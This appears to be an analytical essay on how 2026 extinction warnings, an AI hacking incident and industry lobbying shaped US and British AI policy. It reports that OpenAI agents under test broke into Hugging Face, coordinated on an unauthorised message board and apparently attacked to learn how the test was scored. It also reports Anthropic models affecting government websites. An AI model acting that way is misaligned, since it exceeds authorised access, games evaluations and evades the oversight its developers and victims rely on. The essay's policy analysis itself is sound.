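In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. METR thought they had attacked mainly to work out how OpenAI scored the test. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, planned an inquiry into the attack. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that he called OpenAI's test "reckless", along with the company's reported failure to take mitigating measures when it discovered the incident. The attack fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but officials could now cite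 something that had happened rather than predictions about future systems.

Employees of AI companies also released a letter that month, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, however, a warning from one person set off a rush of activity in Congress.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their own technology "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He had quit Anthropic after four months as a researcher and given up his equity, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years.

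Company leaders followed within days. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements, and the company emailed congressional offices to ask for a law. Lehane also supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to LaCasse. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

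Officials could also hear from people outside the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, invited members of both parties to a closed briefing planned for mid-September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei presented their own warnings to the UN Security Council.

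### Congress after Coxon's post

Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, but they disagreed on what to do. Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" for a person to shut an AI system down. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee to bring together work now spread across several committees. Moran was more cautious than some of his new allies and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

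Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency. The House was due to meet on only four more days before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres. Many Democrats were already talking about AI as a task for 2027.

Not every Democrat was alarmed. The most senior Democrat on one committee told Solender, on condition of anonymity, that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee because it would save their own staff from having to learn a lot about AI. Support for a select committee therefore did not necessarily mean that a lawmaker believed in the risk.

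The best evidence that Coxon's post mattered comes from the Senate. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating an AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. According to LaCasse, people who knew about the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. The British documents of 2023 contain no evidence this direct that a meeting with an executive influenced policy. Coxon is not known to have met any of the three senators, and he had no lobbyists and spent no money on the election.

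His influence had limits, though. Two days after the post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Senators rarely write a major bill in two days, so the post more likely sped up work that had already begun, which would fit Kingdon's model of policy windows. OpenAI's emails, which arrived the day after the post, and the Hugging Face attack, which had been in the news since July, may also have helped speed up the bill.

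Academics had been warning of extinction for years without causing a rush like this one. Coxon, however, had worked at one of the leading companies, current employees confirmed what he said, and he had given up money to say it. The names of company heads on the 2023 statement had carried similar weight with British parliamentarians. So officials do respond to people without access, at least when those people have worked at an AI company.

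### A Senate bill that ran out of time

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to place AI firms under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. The bill would also let the government block unsafe models, a power that resembles the licensing Altman proposed in 2023. The draft would override state AI laws, as the industry wanted, so both sides had reasons to support the bill and to oppose it.

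By 11 September, senators in the talks were disagreeing again about how far to go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). Five days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut". On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that no committee would act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill, would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

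In 19 days, the bill had gone from gaining momentum to being at a standstill. There is no public evidence that a company stopped it, and OpenAI was openly asking for a law. A company can do that and still oppose the clauses that would burden it most, and private negotiations seldom leave a record of such opposition. But limited legislative time and a real disagreement are enough to explain the delay. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington, the reverse of the usual story in which politicians want rules and companies resist them.

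### What the companies promised the White House

On the day the senators admitted that their talks had stalled, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The accord gave opponents of a law an alternative to cite, though it cannot have caused the stall, which came first.

Five of the six companies sent their chief executives, but accounts differ about who signed for OpenAI. WPXI names Altman, while Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. If it was Brockman, one of the largest donors to the campaign against strict AI rules signed the government's main response to the year's warnings.

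The text is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agrees to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
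2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the reports.

None of the four layers mentions extinction. The line about hacking is the most specific part of the text, and it most likely came from the summer's incidents, since a general warning about superintelligence would not have led anyone to write it. Judging by its specific wording, the accord was more clearly influenced by the attack on Hugging Face than by any essay or briefing.

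Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test without violating the accord. Two of the companies had asked for more than this earlier in the month.

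| Proposal | Who had made it | What the accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators working inside companies | Amodei; Altman promised to match it | An external auditor or evaluator, with no common tests |
| Coordination on the pace of progress | Amodei | Regular meetings about safety standards |
| Global cooperation | Amodei and OpenAI | Nothing in the four layers |
| Mandatory national requirements | OpenAI | A remark that it "may make sense" to put the steps into law later |

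An accord that six rival companies and a president must all sign will usually contain only what the least willing signatory accepts. The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step.

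Five of the six companies, all but xAI, had already promised Joe Biden in 2023 that independent experts could test their models before release. The board committees were new, as was the commitment to check the companies' internal controls as well as their models. But three years later the American government still relied on the companies' consent.

Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The change makes the debate harder to follow because, in most discussions, superintelligence means systems that nobody claims to have built and that Sanders wants to ban. Officials who must use the term for a chatbot on a benefits website have no separate word for what Coxon was warning about.

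### The task force and the talks with China

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. He wrote that its purpose was to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI, though he also said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026).

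The force has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to a Wall Street Journal report on its charter, summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, members are to review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and to recommend improvements that need no new legal powers. Officials said the force would leave risk management mainly to industry. Clayton emphasised competition, saying, "The risk of not being first is high." Sacks, who had persuaded Trump to delay the June order on access to new models, is an outside participant.

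Even so, the force seems to have made demands of the companies almost immediately. When it began work in mid-October, it told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). A government that lets companies police themselves still depends on them to report when something goes wrong. The companies had some reason to take the demand seriously, because one of the force's vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI.

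Trump had also raised the subject with China. On 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The speeches Altman and Amodei gave at the Security Council two days earlier can hardly have been the main cause, because governments prepare summits for months. The incident channel is a modest step, but it is relevant to loss of control, because a rogue AI system in one country could attack computers in the other, and the attack could look like an act of war.

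### Why officials lost patience with AI executives

By late October, the executives' warnings had begun to irritate some of the people they were meant to persuade. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) found that lawmakers and White House advisers regarded AI leaders as a growing political liability. Even officials who favoured the industry wished its leaders would talk less and build safe products. They complained that executives switched between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans".

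Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had complained to Amodei in a letter of 5 October, shortly before Anthropic's expected sale of shares to the public. Moreno asked how the company could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product could lead to their extinction. He quoted Coxon and the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. He also cited Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that the senator wanted Amodei to talk instead about what the technology could do for national security.

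Moreno objected to the estimates' effect on the public and did not argue that they were wrong. A chief executive who followed his advice would talk less about extinction but could still think it just as likely. By contrast, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Curi that chief executives like Altman wanted the world to accept some bad outcomes in return for the benefits, and that nobody should trust billionaires with such decisions. Khanna takes the warning seriously and supports a ban on superintelligence.

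The administration's dispute with Anthropic was over how open the company had been about incidents in which its models had affected government websites. Amodei attended the White House gathering in late September without disclosing them. Anthropic told officials on 8 October, nine days after signing a promise to stop its models from accessing systems in unintended ways, and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete, and that it was working with the Super Intelligence Force on a reporting process. AI companies also say the administration's current process is unclear.

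Officials were therefore asking for less talk about hypothetical catastrophes and faster reports of real failures. A company can meet both demands, but doing so is awkward when its warnings rest partly on those failures. The episode also shows that access can backfire, since officials later resented Amodei for what he had not said when he met with the president.

Anthropic had broadly opposed federal preemption of state laws, and distrust grew when it circulated a draft AI safety bill that included such preemption. A senior Anthropic policy official later retreated from parts of the bill. The company said it opposes preemption unless there are rigorous federal rules, so whether it had changed its position depends on how rigorous the rules in its draft were. Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom the industry's donors had helped to defeat, accused OpenAI of making vague proposals and ultimately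 wanting to stop states from regulating.

Critics also attacked the bill for defining an AI catastrophe as an incident that causes 50 deaths or more, which may have sounded callous, as if 49 deaths were acceptable. But a lower threshold makes a law cover more incidents, and state laws in California and elsewhere also define catastrophe by a number of deaths. Most surveys of experts use far higher thresholds, such as the 10 million deaths in the 2026 survey of national security practitioners. A company that wanted the law to cover only extinction would have chosen a much higher number than 50.

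Curi quotes people who were willing to complain, and her article doesn't indicate how common their view is. It suggests that executives' warnings can lose force through repetition or because of how the executives behave. The warnings continued in November, when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams. Meta's executives had not signed the 2023 extinction statement. The statistician Will Fithian noted that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene.

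### Bills before Congress in December

The midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. They can't pass an AI law alone, because they need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

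The new Congress would have several proposals to consider. Unless otherwise noted, the descriptions of their terms come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Require audits and incident reports; let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in June; Trahan was revising it |
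| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a means of shutdown; let the homeland security secretary order one after certain catastrophic incidents | Lieu planned to push for it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until a federal agency exists to oversee it | Introduced in September |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna (D) | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist; criminal penalties | Planned |
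| Senate safety bill, as Stan described it | Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models; override state laws | Talks had stalled in September |

The FRONTIER Act has the broadest support, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Its Republican author, Obernolte, rejected licences for frontier AI in 2024, but his bill would let the government halt work on a model, whether it is still inside the company or already released. He introduced the bill in June, before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's post, so neither could have prompted it. The bill would also have given the industry much of the preemption it wanted. Its original text bars states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

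Trahan's revision of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand. She also wants to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without him. With a Democratic majority, she no longer needs his support to pass the bill in the House, but without its Republican author, the four Republican votes it needs in the Senate will be harder to win.

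The Sanders and Casar bill goes furthest, but how much it would ban depends on its definition of superintelligence. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. If a model has to meet every criterion, the ban may cover nothing that exists, but if one is enough, it could cover models that companies were already using, since OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems. In early December, Sanders said on the Senate floor that it was "insane" to continue building a technology that many experts say people cannot control, and called for treating AI as a national emergency, according to WPXI.

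More of the proposals concern loss of control than in 2023, though not all do. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington wants companies to report "loss of control over autonomous agents" as a separate category. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers liable when their agents hack someone, letting victims sue over an event that once seemed hypothetical.

Democrats had not decided who should lead their work on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee and acknowledged a perception that "we haven't done anything" in the three years since Chuck Schumer brought technology leaders together. Schumer's group had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. In the House, some incoming committee leaders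 lobbied against a select committee because it would take work away from them. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, had not said where he stood on the idea.

In November, Democrats and Republicans formed an informal House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which attracted more than two dozen members. Don Beyer is one of its leaders. The caucus plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out what happened, so legislators will still depend partly on companies to explain their own failures. Cruz hoped the parties could find common ground "on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress.

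### Britain without a bill

The British government heard many of the same warnings and also declined to legislate. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI, despite Labour's manifesto promise. The next day, Alex Sobel introduced his superintelligence bill without the government's support.

On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, which the government had decided against in its 2023 white paper. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee started from human rights rather than extinction. Select committee inquiries take months, so this one was unlikely to be a reaction to a post published six days earlier. A comprehensive law could cover both kinds of harm, but the committee can only recommend legislation.

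### Attention, promises and law

The events of 2026 had very different results depending on what counts as a response.

| Result | Examples by early December 2026 | Obligation on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Calls for action in Congress, Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI, the Super Intelligence Force, talks with China | None in itself |
| Voluntary commitments | The White House Accord, Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges on outside evaluators | A promise, with no legal penalty for breaking it |
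| Binding law | Two California laws on independent assessment and auditors | Legal duties, but the main deadlines are in 2028 and 2029 |

People with little access did a lot to draw attention to the risk. A former employee's post prompted dozens of legislators to speak, and an earlier accident had made them more receptive. The voluntary commitments came from a White House meeting between the president and the best-connected people in the industry. Access may have helped produce the accord, but its terms were weaker than the measures Amodei and OpenAI had publicly said they wanted. Either Trump or other signatories refused stricter terms, or Amodei and OpenAI didn't press very hard for them.

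A more ordinary benefit of access is learning about policy that the government has not made public. In August, the White House shared an outline of its earlier safety framework, a voluntary process for reviewing new models, with a handful of companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen AI safety advocates, from the left and the right, had to write a letter asking for them, and the non-profit Protect Democracy went to court, LaCasse reports.

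No federal law on frontier AI safety had followed by early December. The binding rules came from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills around the time of Coxon's post. One requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, organisations that can independently assess the risks of new frontier models. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. The September warnings did not produce these bills, since legislators had to write and pass them before Newsom could sign them. Neither contains the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024.

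In Utah, HB 286, a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the senate, and Broadband Breakfast credits the letter with helping to stop it. This case has both a documented contact and the outcome the sender wanted, which no one has established for most of the year's warnings. It is not known whether a company had asked the White House to write.

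## Whether extinction warnings serve the companies that give them

By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were telling governments that AI might escape human control and asking for laws that would bind both companies. Many people suspect such warnings are good for business. If they are right, officials should treat a chief executive's fear as weak evidence of danger and closely examine any rules the company proposes. Critics on the left and the right share the suspicion but disagree about what the companies gain.

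### The case against the companies

An extinction warning could benefit the company that gives it even if nobody there believes it. A company that says its product could end humanity is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors and generals. Officials who accept the warning need someone to explain it, and few people outside the companies have worked with unreleased models. While officials study future systems, they have less time to write rules for products already on sale. If they act on the warning, they may require licences for the most capable models, and a rich company can afford a licence more easily than a new competitor can.

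Kayser-Bril (2026) wrote *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. He argues that AI executives distract from documented harms by drawing attention to threats that don't yet exist. He compares AI companies with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, but he considers the AI executives' tactic new. Even the nuclear industry, he writes, always played down the risk of catastrophe.

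Kayser-Bril's main example of success is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In a September 2023 speech, she repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act. Two earlier documents, one from the US government in 2016 and one from the Commission in 2021, did not list societal collapse among AI's risks.

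The speech shows that the statement reached a very senior official, but not what its signatories wanted. Many of them were scientists with no AI company to protect. Officials also had good reason to discuss more extreme risks in 2023 than in 2016 or 2021, because AI had become far more capable. Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was a secret plan. He thinks executives more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

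He also accuses Elon Musk and other executives of duplicity, because they called for a pause in March 2023 and then did not pause. Their failure to pause is weaker evidence of duplicity than it looks, since a person can want all companies to pause together without being willing to pause alone. Musk's decision to start another AI company that year is harder to reconcile with his warning.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the accusation from the right on 14 October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had written that he was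 "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei also rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, while LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company. Sacks, as a venture capitalist, had an interest of his own. Calling Anthropic "principally responsible" was also an exaggeration, because about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures in 2025, by OpenAI's count, and one company could not have been behind most of them.

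Kayser-Bril thinks warnings help companies avoid regulation, while Sacks thinks they lead to too much of it. Either could be right about a particular company at a particular time, but the same warning can't be strong evidence for both. Anyone who says warnings serve the companies therefore needs to say which rules the companies want and whom those rules would hurt.

### The dispute over licences

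The suspicion that companies want rules to keep out competitors dates mainly from May 2023, when Sam Altman asked senators to create an agency to license the most capable models. That week, Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* called the idea "Sam Altman's regulatory moat". The group belongs to the political network of Charles Koch, who campaigns against strict AI rules. Supporters of regulation also objected. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) described licences as impractical and anti-competitive, but called for a dedicated regulator and binding standards.

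*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, makes the most detailed objection. Its 11 authors include Deborah Raji, who complained about the guest list at Chuck Schumer's forum. The paper describes a proposal by OpenAI researchers for two kinds of licence. A company would need one to release a high-risk model widely, and might need another to develop it, because thieves could steal the model before its release or the company might use it only internally. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face strengthened the case for a development licence, because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test.

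Guha and colleagues doubt that an agency could run either scheme well. Regulators can crash-test cars because they know how people drive, but a general-purpose model has no single task, so a regulator would have to set a safety standard without knowing how people will use the model. Developers also update their models often, and someone would have to decide which updates need a new licence. Guha and colleagues also warn that licensing could give established companies an advantage even if it served a legitimate purpose.

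Delay is one way this could happen. In the paper's comparison with American drug regulation, the median review of a standard application took 10.1 months in 2018. If AI reviews took as long, a start-up with $30 million that spends $3 million a month would run out of money before its review ended, while an established company could keep selling its existing models.

How much this matters depends on which models need a licence. If a rule covers only models that cost $1 billion to train, $2 million of legal work adds 0.2% to the cost, and no small company is affected. But a threshold based on cost could miss a cheap, dangerous model, as Newsom objected when he vetoed SB 1047. A threshold based on capability would catch that model, but it would also cover more and more small developers as training became cheaper. Guha and colleagues expect this and think it could overwhelm the licensing agency.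 They would rather have companies report harmful incidents and have the government oversee independent auditors.

### What experts on AI policy told Wei and colleagues

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence over policymakers. A good law that companies helped to write is therefore not capture. They point out that most people who discuss capture in AI mean only the version Sacks had in mind, in which established companies support strict rules to keep out competitors. Their definition also includes cases in which companies weaken or prevent rules.

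Wei conducted 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staff member, five academics and researchers, six people from American civil society, and four from think tanks in the EU and Britain. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Wei showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

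| Channel | Interviews | How it works | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems officials consider and how they define them | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies put their case to officials directly | Private meetings, dinners and trade association lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and computing power influence what researchers study | Universities that can't study large models without a company's computers |
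| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or publish only favourable ones | Disclosing little about training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' technical or social standing | Politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage | Sponsored articles and events held jointly with news outlets |

None of the published examples of agenda-setting is a warning about extinction. Interviewees mostly described arguments against regulation, such as the race with China, the economic value of open models and a supposed choice between safety and innovation. An AI ethics researcher said companies kept attention on text and image generation, so that police, military and surveillance uses received less scrutiny. Another researcher described executives who used their reputation for expertise to calm officials, claiming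 that "the builders" understand AI and therefore don't fear it.

Some experts worried about the companies that warn most about extinction. Anthropic had published a safety policy in 2023, and several companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House. One interviewee feared that these policies and commitments essentially set the agenda for regulation, because officials start from what companies already do. A former congressional staff member said large companies may want the law to require their existing practices, since this costs them little and forces competitors to adopt the same practices.

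Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, and rules that would burden the businesses using a model instead of its developer. They also worried that agencies would not enforce the rules, as happened when Facebook let advertisers target housing ads by race. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said AI companies had no reason to seek such protection because they were not yet making money from their products. That argument was out of date by September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

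Wei and colleagues propose several remedies. Governments could hire more technical staff and pay for public computing power, so that they depend less on companies for information. Academics and auditors need funding from outside the industry. Civil society groups should have access before anyone drafts a bill, because the first draft determines much of what follows. Wei and colleagues also recommend more disclosure of lobbying and stricter rules for officials who leave to join companies, although most interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough. Many interviewees saw no good remedy for officials' deference to famous executives.

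The counts record experts' opinions about companies' influence. Experts described agenda-setting as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, but this does not show how often it changed a policy. Wei's list may have reminded interviewees of channels they would not have mentioned unprompted, and the sample was not random. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and coauthors warn readers against concluding that they had.

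The study also covers only companies and leaves out other sources of influence, such as donors and research organisations. These include RAND, which paid for the study and where Wei was a fellow.

### The case for sincerity

Several of the people giving these warnings held their views before they had AI companies to protect. In February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk has voiced similar fears for more than a decade. Their early warnings cannot have been meant to advertise a product, because the product did not yet exist. But their fears became useful soon afterwards, when OpenAI presented itself to donors and researchers as a safe alternative to commercial laboratories.

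Most leaders of the largest technology companies have dismissed the risk of extinction from AI. If warnings about it were good for their companies, more of them would probably give them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies depend on, so it would benefit as much as anyone from a belief that AI is immensely powerful.

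Mark Zuckerberg apparently thought that talk of extinction would be bad for business. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz recounts that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. The account is evidence that a technology leader tried to keep the subject away from policymakers nine years before Altman and others brought it to them.

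Warnings plausibly benefit a small company that needs attention more than a giant that already has customers. If so, the charge of self-interest applies to a few AI developers and not to the technology industry as a whole. A more innocent reason those developers worry more is that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely both to start an AI company and to think that AI could go terribly wrong.

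Scientists who earn nothing from AI companies also fear that AI could cause human extinction, and Jacob Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic before warning about it. Companies are therefore very unlikely to have invented the concern for commercial reasons, though this evidence is less useful for judging why a particular executive repeats it.

Some leaders also softened their language as their companies grew. In November 2023, Altman said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. A month later, Amodei published a long essay on how much good AI could do. If their warnings had mainly been advertising, it would be odd to cut back on them while OpenAI and Anthropic were raising large sums.

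Critics can explain the change by saying that fear attracts attention to a young company, while optimism suits a mature one that needs customers and political allies. But they would also have to explain why both companies' warnings grew stronger again in 2026, shortly before their expected share sales. A theory that fits both stronger and weaker warnings predicts little. The companies' tone may instead have changed because of what they were learning about their own models, or because companies must disclose serious risks to people who buy their shares.

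### What the companies said and what they lobbied for

A company's actions are better evidence of whether its extinction warnings serve its interests than the tone of those warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked officials for specific rules or exemptions, and readers can compare these requests with what the companies' leaders said in public.

In the spring of 2023, Altman toured the world's capitals calling for global regulation of AI. But *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) cites documents obtained from the European Commission that show OpenAI had spent the previous year trying to reduce its obligations under the EU's AI Act. In a September 2022 paper, the company told officials that GPT-3 was not itself "a high-risk system", the category with the strictest duties. It objected to an amendment that would have put AI in that category if it produced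 text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment. Legislators had also added an exemption that, according to Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now, "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". These changes followed OpenAI's contact with policymakers, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose AI, so OpenAI's own contribution is unclear. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had requested its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

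OpenAI's lobbying does not show that Altman's warnings were false. GPT-3 could not have threatened humanity, and someone who fears much more capable systems can consistently oppose strict duties for a weak one. Most of the lobbying took place before ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI can't have planned the warnings of 2023 as cover for that lobbying. But OpenAI wanted to exempt uses in schools and hiring, where present harms occur. Its leaders were asking for rules on future systems while the company resisted rules on its current products, much as Kayser-Bril describes.

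Altman later dropped the idea of licences. In May 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he also asked at the hearing for regulation that "does not slow us down". In June 2026, he again lobbied Congress against compulsory approval and asked it instead to give the Commerce Department more money for testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

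Altman asked for licences when many senators wanted regulation, then rejected them under a new administration that did not want it. This reversal counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted licences to keep out competitors, because the company had become richer and better able to comply, which gave it less reason to oppose them. The reversal is not good evidence of firm conviction either, since Altman's position changed when the politics did.

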